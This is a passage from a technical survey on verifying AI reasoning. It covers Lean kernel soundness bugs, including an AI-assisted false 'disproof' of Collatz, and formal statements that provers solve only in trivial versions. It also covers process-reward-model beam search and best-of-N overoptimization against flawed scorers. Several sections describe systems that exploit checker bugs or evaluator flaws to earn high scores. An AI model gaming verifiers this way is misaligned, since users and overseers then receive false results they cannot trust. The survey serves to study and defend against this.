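Lean's kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 it turned out to have exploitable bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes the most serious case. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about number sequences generated by a simple rule. The kernel accepted the proof because it didn't check part of an unusual kind of definition. Three days later, another researcher reduced the exploit to a short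 proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

The false proof had also passed a version of nanoda, an independent checker, that was a week out of date. Nanoda had a different bug from the kernel's, and the proof exploited both. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. A second checker, like a second reward model, catches the first one's errors only to the extent that the two fail on different inputs.

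AI systems also help people find such bugs. A Lean (2026) release note credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding an earlier kernel bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault that the security company Trail of Bits found while using GPT-5.6. The fault was outside the kernel, in the code that extracts parts of strings, and because of it Lean displayed a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct.

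So f is not quite zero, and its value depends on the generator. Ordinary mathematics will hardly ever trigger these bugs, since the one in the Collatz case required special code that sends a definition directly to the kernel. A system rewarded for any accepted proof is more likely to find them, especially if the statement is false. Running several up-to-date checkers makes the bugs much harder to exploit.

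### Statements that miss their target

The formal statement is a more common source of error. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a check of 26 Lean files supporting the site's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

Some mistakes in stating a theorem in Lean come to light when attempts to prove it fail. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that allows all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove that version in Lean, and the failure may lead someone to the mistake.

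Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval with its endpoints) reaches a maximum. The correct version states that some point x has a value at least as high as that of every point y. Reversing the order of "some x" and "every y" gives the statement that for every y there is some x with a value at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself.

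A prover that works through a list of problems will solve the accidentally easy ones first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements are trivial by mistake, and a system proves 45 of these and 19 of the other 950. All 64 proofs are valid, but 70 percent of them prove something other than the intended statement. In a real case, the AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only in a weaker version than he had intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that nobody had noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

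The website Left to Solve invites people to use AI agents to work on 45,232 open problems, and news reports in December 2026 said 2,616 had been solved. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a critical blog post, points out that thousands of accepted proofs still need review and that many have already turned out to address the wrong question.

Even specialists make these mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. They reviewed every statement carefully, then had AI models audit them. The audit found that the team had made mistakes in 11 of the 50, and that 7 of the published papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial ones. The team corrected all of these before release.

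Advanced statements are harder to check because they rest on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made the statement false. But the proof's existence doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

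Developers can also ask AI models to compare the formal and informal versions, but this reintroduces a fallible evaluator. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a project in which Meta translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on AI models to check the meaning. For one book, Meta claimed success in its paper on 56 percent of the target statements, but Lean users who examined them judged that none were accurate. Anthropic also used AI models to compare its Lean refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the printed proof, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

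Search can expose bad statements. The maintainers of a public collection of open problems in Lean, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), regularly run AI provers on it and revise a statement when a result reveals a mistake. They had corrected 291 mistakes by May 2026, when their paper appeared. By October, Browning and colleagues counted 511 corrections in a collection of 3,604 statements. These runs are good at catching statements that are false or far too easy, but a person who knows the subject has to read the statements to find those that are slightly wrong and still hard to prove.

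## Searching over reasoning steps with fallible verifiers, 2024 to 2026

Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but language models do most of their reasoning in ordinary words, for which no exact checker exists. A *process reward model* is a neural network that scores each step of such reasoning. With these scores, a system can drop weak partial solutions early and use its computing power on better ones. Because the scores are estimates, the system will sometimes drop good ones too.

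### How the search works

The first process reward models learned from people's judgements of individual steps. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that a model trained on an existing dataset of this kind was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspected this was because GPT-4 had written the dataset's solutions, while their own generator was a version of PaLM 2. They therefore had their generator continue from each step several times and trained the process reward model on how often it reached the right answer. If six of ten continuations from a step are correct, the target score for that step is 0.6. The score estimates how likely this generator is to finish correctly from there.

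Beam search then works much as it does in translation, with a sentence or paragraph of reasoning in place of a word. The process reward model scores the partial solutions after each step, and the system returns the complete solution with the highest score. With a beam width of four and four continuations for each partial solution, the system compares 16 candidates at every step.

Searching over steps is attractive because the generator no longer has to write a whole solution without a mistake. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the generator has a one in four chance of writing a good step each time. About one complete attempt in a million will be right. But a system that draws 16 candidates for each step, and always picks a good one when there is one, will finish correctly about 90 percent of the time after generating only 160 steps.

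He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, proved a similar advantage for beam search that ranks partial solutions by the generator's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. Under the best-of-N guarantees they compare it with, the number of samples required can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Their proof assumes that the right partial solution is always more probable than its rivals. Without this assumption, a beam of width 1 can lose the right solution at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. They also recommend discarding continuations that rarely appear in the samples, because many rare ones together can crowd the right one out of the beam. Cohen and Beck took a similar precaution by limiting improbable words in translation.

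### Why early errors cost more

Beam search cannot return to a partial solution it has discarded. If it drops the last good one at the second step, it can only extend bad ones from then on. A scoring error at the end does less damage because the right answer is still among the completed solutions, where a vote, a second evaluator or a person could select it.

The risk of a fatal error accumulates over a long solution, as it does over a long plan in a world model. The risk per step is probably highest at the start, when the answer is still far away and hard to predict. Joo and Klabjan (2026) assume this pattern in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, based on earlier experiments.

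Joo and Klabjan also show that, as in best-of-N, extra candidates at each step raise both the chance of including a good step and the chance that a bad one gets a high score by luck. With a weak generator, a few good steps compete with many bad ones, so these lucky scores matter more.

### Results from 2024

Snell and colleagues tested these methods on competition mathematics problems. Beam search beat best-of-N when the computing budget was small, but the advantage disappeared at large budgets. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, beam search also did better on medium and hard questions but showed signs of overoptimization on easy ones, and no method helped much on the hardest. The generator usually solves easy questions without help, so search has little to gain, and scoring errors can still do harm.

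Choosing the best search method for each level of question difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. This figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best search method also depends on the generator and the process reward model. With a suitable method, a 3-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on mathematics tests. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that beam search with a process reward model made a 3-billion-parameter model about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter one on three mathematics datasets. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use guided search, but they need to know how wide a beam their evaluator is accurate enough to guide.

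### A limit on the number of candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a limit from the optimizer's curse. Suppose that a pool of n candidates contains one right step, whose true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. Each score equals true quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The largest error among the n − 1 wrong steps averages roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)). The right step is therefore expected to score higher than the best-looking wrong one only if

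Δ > σ√(2 log(n − 1))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

In Dalal and colleagues' system, each of the k partial solutions in the beam gets k continuations, so the pool has k² candidates and the widest useful beam is the square root of n, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Widest useful beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
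| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Because the ratio is squared inside an exponential, a modest improvement in the evaluator allows a much wider search.

The researchers compared two evaluators, a process reward model and *perplexity*, on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model that generated it, and it needs no extra training. The search selected for low perplexity. The table shows accuracy without selection (width 1) and with a beam of width 4.

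| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With perplexity, the effect of the wider beam on accuracy ranged from a 5.4-point drop to a 0.1-point gain. With the process reward model, the wider beam raised accuracy in every comparison, by 3.4 to 8.9 points, and each gain was about twice its standard error. The two declines with perplexity were at most 1.5 times their standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

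These results fit the formula but hardly test it. Dalal and colleagues inferred the useful width for each evaluator from the accuracy results, without measuring Δ or σ. They also tried no beam wider than four, because one run at that width on one subject took about a week on a high-end graphics processor. The experiment therefore does not show at what width the process reward model would have stopped helping.

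The formula is also conservative. At Δ/σ = 1 it allows fewer than three candidates, yet with 16 candidates the right one still has the highest score 26 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick, and is among the top four 61 percent of the time. Beyond the limit, the top candidate is probably wrong, but choosing by score can still be better than choosing at random. This agrees with the earlier best-of-N example, in which more search never did harm when errors were normally distributed. If the declines with perplexity are real, random noise alone doesn't explain them, and perplexity must have systematically favoured wrong steps, perhaps because they were fluent.

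A small gap between the two highest scores is one warning sign that the search may choose the wrong path. Mistral answered 63.0 percent of biology questions correctly without selection and 59.7 percent with a beam of width 4 scored by perplexity. In one case the search preferred a wrong path to the right one by 0.009, and the margin was below 0.1 in 44 percent of 2,770 selections. These gaps are hard to interpret without the scale of the scores, so a direct test is safer. Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions before trying a wider beam.

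### Keeping different lines of reasoning

A wide beam loses the correct partial solution only if several wrong ones outscore it. This protects well against independent scoring errors, but a process reward model that overrates one flawed argument probably overrates variations of it too, and these can fill the beam and push out the correct solution.

Joo and Klabjan's *maximin search* therefore keeps the set of partial solutions with the highest value of

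sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities)

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and is computed from the process reward model's internal features. The second sum covers every ordered pair of solutions in the set, including each solution paired with itself. B is the trust setting, and B = 0 gives ordinary beam search.

Suppose the system can keep two of three partial solutions. The first two score 0.80 each and are nearly identical, with a similarity of 1. The third scores 0.70 and has a similarity of 0 to both. The near-identical pair is worth 1.60 − 2B, because its similarities add up to 4, counting each solution's similarity to itself, and B is multiplied by the square root of that sum. A mixed pair's similarities add up to 2, so it is worth 1.50 − 1.41B. At B = 0.1 the system keeps the near-identical pair, and at B = 0.3 it keeps a mixed pair.

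If similar solutions have similar scoring errors, and B limits the size of those errors, the penalty is the largest total error the set could contain. The system therefore picks the set with the best worst case, much like Gillen's choice among possible utility functions.

The researchers tested two small generators on four mathematics benchmarks, with 16 or 64 solutions in parallel. Maximin search had the best result in 14 of the 16 settings, including four ties. They report an average relative gain of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary beam search with the same process reward model. Much of this gain comes from two sets of 30 very hard problems, where a rise from 4.4 to 8.9 percent on one set counts as a doubling. On the two larger benchmarks, the average gain was 1.9 percentage points. With 16 solutions, the method added only 0.27 percent to the running time.

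Maximin search was also less sensitive to noise. On 100 problems, adding random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores reduced accuracy by 12.7 percent for ordinary beam search and 1.4 percent for maximin search. On the same problems, maximin search had an accuracy of 71 percent with B fixed at 0.03, 78 percent at 0.1, 77 percent at 0.3 and 74 percent at 1. The standard version, which adjusts B according to how much the scores vary within a solution, reached 79 percent.

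### Going back

Another remedy is to let the system undo a step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example of how small errors accumulate. At each step, a generator writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and a response is valid if it contains no *c*. A correct sampler would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier overrates every partial response ending in *a* by 10 percent, a sampler that only moves forward picks *a* 52.4 percent of the time at each step.

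The verifier's error does not grow from step to step, but its effect accumulates as the sampler repeats it. Over 100 steps, the sampler produces about 52 a's instead of 50, well within the normal variation of 5 either way. Over 10,000 steps, it produces 5,238 instead of 5,000, a difference of nearly five times the normal variation, so almost none of the outputs resemble those of a correct sampler.

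The researchers' algorithm, VGB, moves through partial responses at random. Half the time it stays where it is, which the proof requires. Otherwise it chooses between these moves, with probabilities proportional to their weights:

- **Add a step.** The weight is the generator's probability of that step times the verifier's score for the extended response.
- **Remove the last step.** The weight is the verifier's score for the current response.

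Overrating a partial response makes the system more likely to enter it and also more likely to back out of it. In the long run these effects cancel, and how often the system visits a finished response depends only on the probability the generator assigns it and its final score. If the final scores are exact, errors in the intermediate scores slow the search but do not distort the result.

Backtracking also helps when the verifier detects a bad step only after the next one has been generated. VGB can then go back and try something else, whereas a sampler that only moves forward cannot use this information.

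This protection takes a lot of computation. Under the main guarantee, the number of moves grows roughly with the square of the response length, so a 100-step response may take on the order of 10,000 moves. The system may also have to start again if it stops at an unfinished response. The guarantee requires that intermediate scores are never wrong by more than a fixed factor, but Rohatgi and colleagues proved a weaker result for errors that are small only on average.

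The experiments with VGB used simple tasks. When a language model completed strings of balanced brackets, none of the tested settings of two common methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote tests for a Python function, VGB matched the desired distribution of lengths better than the forward-only sampler did, but matched the distribution of data types no better. Most gains required extra computation. The experiments stopped at the first complete response, a stopping rule the theorem does not cover, and did not include long mathematical solutions.

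### A trust exponent

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, gave trust its own parameter, α. Their system builds N solutions separately. At each step, the generator proposes a continuation, and the system accepts it with probability

(step score × outlook score)^α

The step score is a process reward model's estimate of the chance that the step is correct. The outlook score comes from a second network, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. This second score matters because a step can be correct without making progress. In one example, beam search with step scores alone kept listing correct terms of a sequence and never reached the argument that solves the problem. If the system rejects C proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring higher scores. At the end, it chooses the answer by a vote over the N solutions.

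When α = 0, the scores have no influence. If two proposals have combined scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the system is 1.5 times as likely to accept the first at α = 1 and 58 times as likely at α = 10. N and C set the search effort, but raising α also increases it because the system rejects more proposals. The average number of tokens (words or word fragments) generated per question rose from 10,138 at α = 1 to 16,093 at α = 20.

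The table shows accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator paired with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, with N = C = 5 for all search methods. The process reward model was trained on problems from the MATH training set, so ScienceQA was outside its training data.

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% |
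| Beam search with step scores | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| The same, with a final vote | 78.4% | 62.1% | 57.0% |
| Guided self-consistency, α = 1 | 80.1% | 66.5% | 59.5% |
| Guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 81.1% | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| Guided self-consistency, α = 20 | 80.6% | 69.6% | 62.5% |

Beam search helped on familiar problems but badly hurt results on ScienceQA. Much of that harm came from choosing the final answer by highest score, since choosing it by vote instead raised the average by 11 points. The new sampling method added several more points. The second network was not the main reason for this gain, since guided self-consistency still averaged 61.8 percent at α = 10 with step scores alone.

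Fadeeva and colleagues also tried beams up to width 8, twice the maximum Dalal and colleagues tested, on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Wider beams remained competitive on MATH. With step scores, accuracy began to fall at a width of about three on ScienceQA and five on OlympiadBench, a set of harder mathematics problems. Guided self-consistency stayed among the best methods at nearly every budget.

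The researchers tested it with corrupted scores by adding increasing amounts of random noise to both networks' outputs. Accuracy generally fell as the noise grew, though the size of the drop varied by benchmark. Guided self-consistency was comparatively stable, most clearly on ScienceQA, where the beam searches lost more accuracy.

A higher α still makes the system more vulnerable to scoring errors. If the logarithm of a solution's score is never wrong by more than δ, the method's target probabilities shift by at most tanh(αδ/2). For errors of about 10 percent (δ = 0.1), this bound is 5 percent at α = 1, 46 percent at α = 10 and 76 percent at α = 20. The best α is also uncertain. It was 10 in the main results but usually 3 to 5 in a separate test on 100-question samples.

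Consistent misjudgement is a harder test than random noise. One ScienceQA question asked whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically, but the process reward model gave higher scores to solutions that compared the words' meanings. An unguided vote gave the right answer, and guidance from the model changed it to the wrong one.

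### Less trust without less search

All three methods let a system keep many candidates while limiting the damage from a wrong score, but they protect against different errors and have different drawbacks.

| Method | What limits trust | Effect on search effort | Errors it handles best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin search | Penalty B on similar solutions | Almost none | Errors that similar solutions share |
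| Backtracking (VGB) | The option of removing a step | Many more moves for long answers | Small errors that accumulate, and late warnings |
| Guided self-consistency | Exponent α and a final vote | More rejected proposals as α rises | Random errors in individual scores |

Maximin search comes closest to having a separate trust setting, because changing B affects which partial solutions survive but not how many the system generates. VGB depends less on intermediate scores by searching more, but it relies fully on the final score. It therefore suits tasks with a reliable test of finished answers, such as running a program. Guided self-consistency does not need such a test, but its vote requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. The three studies used different tasks and generators, so the sizes of their gains don't show which method is best.

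### Searching or verifying

A developer with spare computing power can also use it to make the verifier's scores more accurate. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. One question asks for a 1992 video game that meets several obscure conditions. The open model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 web searches to propose an answer and 18 to check one. The verifier was the same model with different instructions.

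Starting from a majority vote among eight answers, the researchers either added more answers or checked the existing ones:

| GLM-4.5 on BrowseComp | Extra web searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 8 answers | – | 35.7% |
| Vote among 32 answers | about 560 | 40.8% |
| Vote among 8 answers, weighted by the verifier | about 100 | 45% |

Each web search used to check an answer improved accuracy about ten times as much as one used to look for an answer. With 100 questions, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 10 points, but a second model, K2, showed the same pattern. Searching more for answers had little effect because finding the right one was no longer the main difficulty. On 67 percent of the questions, at least one of GLM-4.5's 32 attempts was right, but the vote often failed to pick the right answer.

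Checking each answer several times can help further. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, it raised K2's accuracy from 31 to 36 percent. Under the formula of Dalal and colleagues, the benefit could be large. Averaging four independent scores halves σ, and if that raises Δ/σ from 1.5 to 3, the largest useful pool grows from 4 candidates to 91. But checks by the same model probably share many errors, as the members of reward model ensembles do.

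Verification is a less effective use of computing when checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding one, so Zeng and colleagues did not use a verifier on xbench-DeepSearch, another web search benchmark. Verification can also be a poor choice when the verifier is much larger than the generator, as in the experiments of Fadeeva and colleagues. Generating 25 solutions and taking a simple vote required slightly less computing there than generating five and weighting their votes with the process reward model. The simple vote averaged 56.2 percent over the five benchmarks, and the weighted vote averaged 54.5 percent. The weighted vote did better only on MATH, the source of the process reward model's training problems, by 78.0 to 76.5 percent.

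## Separate parameters for search and trust, 2025 to 2026

In plain best-of-N, the number of candidates sets both the search effort and the influence of the evaluator's errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, as a result, generating too many candidates can make the selected answer worse.

### What the choice of N has to balance

Huang and colleagues judge a method by its *regret*, which is how far the expected true quality of its outputs falls short of an ideal policy's. Their bound on regret depends on the evaluator's error, ε, and the coverage coefficient, C. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between score and true quality, measured on the generator's ordinary responses. C is the average, over the ideal policy's responses, of how many times as probable each one is under that policy as under the generator. It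 is large when the generator rarely writes what the ideal policy would choose. If 5 percent of the generator's answers are right and the ideal policy picks at random among the right ones, each right answer becomes 20 times as probable, so C = 20.

If scores and true quality lie between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

C/N + ε√N

This leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor. The first term covers the risk that none of the N candidates is good enough, and it shrinks as N grows. The second follows from the fact that best-of-N makes any response at most N times as probable. The average squared error of the selected responses can therefore rise from ε² to at most Nε², which corresponds to a typical error of ε√N. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound develops as follows:

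| N | C/N | ε√N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 252 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is smallest at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), which is 252 here. At 10,000 candidates the bound is useless because it is at least 1, and regret can't exceed 1.

Best-of-N can fall short of what is possible even at the best N. At that N, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), so cutting the evaluator's error ε a hundredfold lowers the bound by a factor of only about 22. Huang and colleagues proved that for every N there is a problem on which best-of-N does about this badly, so a better analysis could not lower the bound much. A system that draws few candidates has too few responses to compete with the ideal policy, while one that draws many also gets rare responses that the evaluator overrates. No method can guarantee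 a regret below a quarter of ε√C, but this limit is much lower than the best-of-N bound and falls a hundredfold when ε does.

The gap appears when the ideal policy favours some responses far more than others. Suppose the ideal policy behaves like the generator, except that it gives 0.1 percent of its probability to responses that the generator writes once in a million attempts. Those responses become 1,000 times as probable, but they hardly affect the average, so C is only about 2. Best-of-N needs a number of candidates closer to the largest ratio than to the average to find them, and the evaluator's errors grow with that number.

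If every answer is either right or wrong, the largest ratio and the average are the same, and a well-chosen N is nearly as good as any method. The chance that no candidate is right then falls exponentially with N instead of in proportion to 1/N. In the example where 5 percent of answers are right, the chance that none of 92 candidates is right is less than 1 percent, and ε√N is still below 0.1. Most mathematics benchmarks mark answers this way, which matters for the experiments below.

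### Soft best-of-n

The simplest way to add a trust setting is to keep the candidates and make the choice among them partly random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a rule that draws n candidates and picks each with probability proportional to

exp(λ × score)

This is selection at a temperature of 1/λ. At λ = 0 the scores have no influence, and as λ grows the rule turns into best-of-n. (The original article uses λ for the temperature itself. The notation here follows Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.)

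If λ stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution converges to the solution of the KL-penalized problem, where each response's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(λ × score). For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between that solution and the actual output distribution is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. Getting this bound below 0.01 nats takes 28 candidates at λ = 1 but about 550,000 at λ = 10. A designer who puts a lot of trust in the evaluator therefore has to sample many more candidates before the rule behaves as intended.

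Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bounded how far the output can move from the base distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence is at most

log(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λ)))

At λ = 2, this is 1.5 nats for 10 candidates, 1.9 for 100 and 1.99 for 1,000, and it never exceeds 2. Under best-of-N, the usual formula gives 1.4, 3.6 and 5.9 nats for the same numbers of candidates. The fraction inside the logarithm also limits how much more probable any single response can become. At λ = 2, that limit is a factor of 7.4, no matter how many candidates the system draws.

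Aminian and colleagues also bounded the regret. When the evaluator makes no errors, their bound is lowest for plain best-of-N, because randomness can only lead to choosing lower-scoring responses. When it does make errors, an intermediate λ can give a lower bound if the evaluator's largest error on any response is far enough above a weighted average of its errors, in which larger errors count more. In a test with a one-billion-parameter generator and prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, quality fell at large N when the reward model was weak, and adding randomness to the choice reduced the fall.

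Their bound for best-of-N stays finite as N grows, while the bound of Huang and colleagues keeps rising. The two results are compatible because they measure the evaluator's error differently. The first uses δ, the largest error in any score. The top-scoring candidate is then at most 2δ worse than the best one in the pool, however large the pool is. But a single rare response with a hugely inflated score makes δ large and the guarantee weak. Huang and colleagues use the average error on ordinary responses, which a designer can measure from a sample but which can be small even when such a response exists.

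Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, so it may rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the scores so that, among the top 5 percent, a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10 percent higher quality than best-of-n. In a second experiment with small trained reward models, some were at odds with true quality throughout, and for those, the best λ was 0.

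Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that having two parameters also makes the method harder to tune. Their program HedgeTune finds λ for a given n, but it needs examples with known true quality. They also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, a single-parameter method that runs best-of-N with a random number of candidates. If scores are evenly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalized distribution. But it doesn't separate search from trust, because the average number of candidates also determines how much the scores count.

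### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one based on the *chi-squared divergence*. This is half the average of (r − 1)² over the base distribution, where r is a response's new probability divided by its base probability. Because it uses r where the KL divergence uses the logarithm of r, it reacts much more strongly when a rare response becomes common. When the one-in-a-million disaster in the earlier example becomes 10 percent likely, the KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000.

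This penalty also limits how much selection can magnify the evaluator's error, ε. The evaluator's average error on a policy's outputs is at most ε times the square root of the policy's own coverage coefficient, and the chi-squared divergence is half the amount by which that coefficient exceeds one.

The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's base probability by a weight:

weight = (score − t)/β, or 0 if the score is below t

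β is the trust setting, and a larger β means less trust. The cutoff t is the normalizing constant, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute t exactly for a language model, because that would require scoring every possible response. *InferenceTimePessimism* therefore estimates it in three steps:

1. The generator writes N responses and the evaluator scores them.
2. The program finds the t at which the weights of these responses average 1.
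3. The program goes through a set of N responses in order and accepts each with probability weight/M, where M is the weight of a response with the highest possible score. It returns the first one it accepts.

The third and last step is *rejection sampling*, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. In theory, this step uses new responses, and if the program accepts none of them, it returns one more response from the generator. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first set of responses and fell back on best-of-N when the program accepted none.

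Suppose there are four responses with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β = 0.5. The program first treats all four scores as above the cutoff t. The weights average 1 if t equals the mean score minus β, or 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05. All four scores are above 0.05, so this cutoff is valid. The weights are 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.9, and dividing them by 4 gives the probabilities 0.075, 0.175, 0.275 and 0.475.

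With β = 0.1, the same assumption gives t = 0.45, which is above two of the scores. The program repeatedly drops the lowest score and recalculates t until every remaining score is above it. This ends with t = 0.6 and only the top response left. That response has a weight of 4 and gets all the probability.

| β | Cutoff t | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.45 | 0.206 | 0.231 | 0.256 | 0.306 |
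| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the highest possible score is 1 and β = 0.5, M is 1.9, and the program accepts the four responses with probabilities of 16, 37, 58 and 100 percent. It looks at 1.9 responses on average before accepting one. At β = 0.1, M is 4 and the program looks at four responses on average.

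M also limits how much more probable any response can become, much as 1/q does for a quantilizer. The cutoff is never lower than the mean score minus β, so M is at most 1 + 1/β, which is 11 when β = 0.1. A KL penalty with the same weight could make a response up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable, and rejection sampling could need that many responses to reproduce the KL-penalized solution.

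### The guarantee for a fixed β

Once N exceeds roughly 1/β times a logarithmic factor, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most about

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The bound no longer contains N, so it also holds for every larger N. The second term is the loss from caution, because a large β keeps the output close to the base distribution even when the scores are right. The third is the loss from trusting the scores, which grows as β shrinks. The two terms are equal at β = ε/√C, where each is ε√C. The total then matches the limit for all methods up to a constant.

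Huang and colleagues call the method *scaling-monotonic*, but it guarantees only a lower bound on quality. If quality is above that bound at some N, it can still fall toward the bound as N rises.

The method also needs more candidates than a well-tuned best-of-N. The number grows in proportion to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε^(2/3) for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues proved that any method that reaches the limit needs at least about 1/ε candidates.

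Suppose 20 percent of responses are correct and score 0.8, one in 1,000 is worthless but scores 1 by exploiting a flaw, and the rest are wrong and score 0. The table compares the share of correct outputs under the three rules. The figures for the second and third rules are for so many candidates that drawing more would not change them.

| Rule | Too little trust | Close to the best setting | Too much trust |
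|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 88.4% (N = 10) | 97.2% (N = 25) | 36.8% (N = 1,000) |
| Soft best-of-n | 55.1% (λ = 2) | 97.0% (λ = 8) | 78.6% (λ = 20) |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 45.6% (β = 0.5) | 99.3% (β = 0.1) | 79.6% (β = 0.001) |

With best-of-N, the designer has to stop near 25 candidates, but soft best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism can use any larger number at their best settings without losing accuracy. InferenceTimePessimism does best here because its weights rise linearly with the score. At β = 0.1, it gives the flawed response only 1.4 times the weight of a correct one, compared with five times under soft best-of-n at λ = 8.

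### What a designer must know to choose β

The formula β = ε/√C requires the evaluator's error, ε, and the coverage coefficient, C, both of which vary from prompt to prompt. Estimating ε requires a sample of ordinary responses whose true quality is known. Estimating C requires knowing how often the generator writes what an ideal policy would choose. A system has neither kind of information for a new question, so the designer has to rely on averages from questions with known answers.

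A harder question can lower the best β by making correct answers rarer, and raise it by making the evaluator less accurate. If the generator is right once in 2,000 attempts instead of once in 20, C is a hundred times as large and the best β is a tenth as large. If the evaluator's error on that question is also ten times as large, the best β doesn't change. A β that is three times too high or too low raises the sum of the three terms by only 44 percent.

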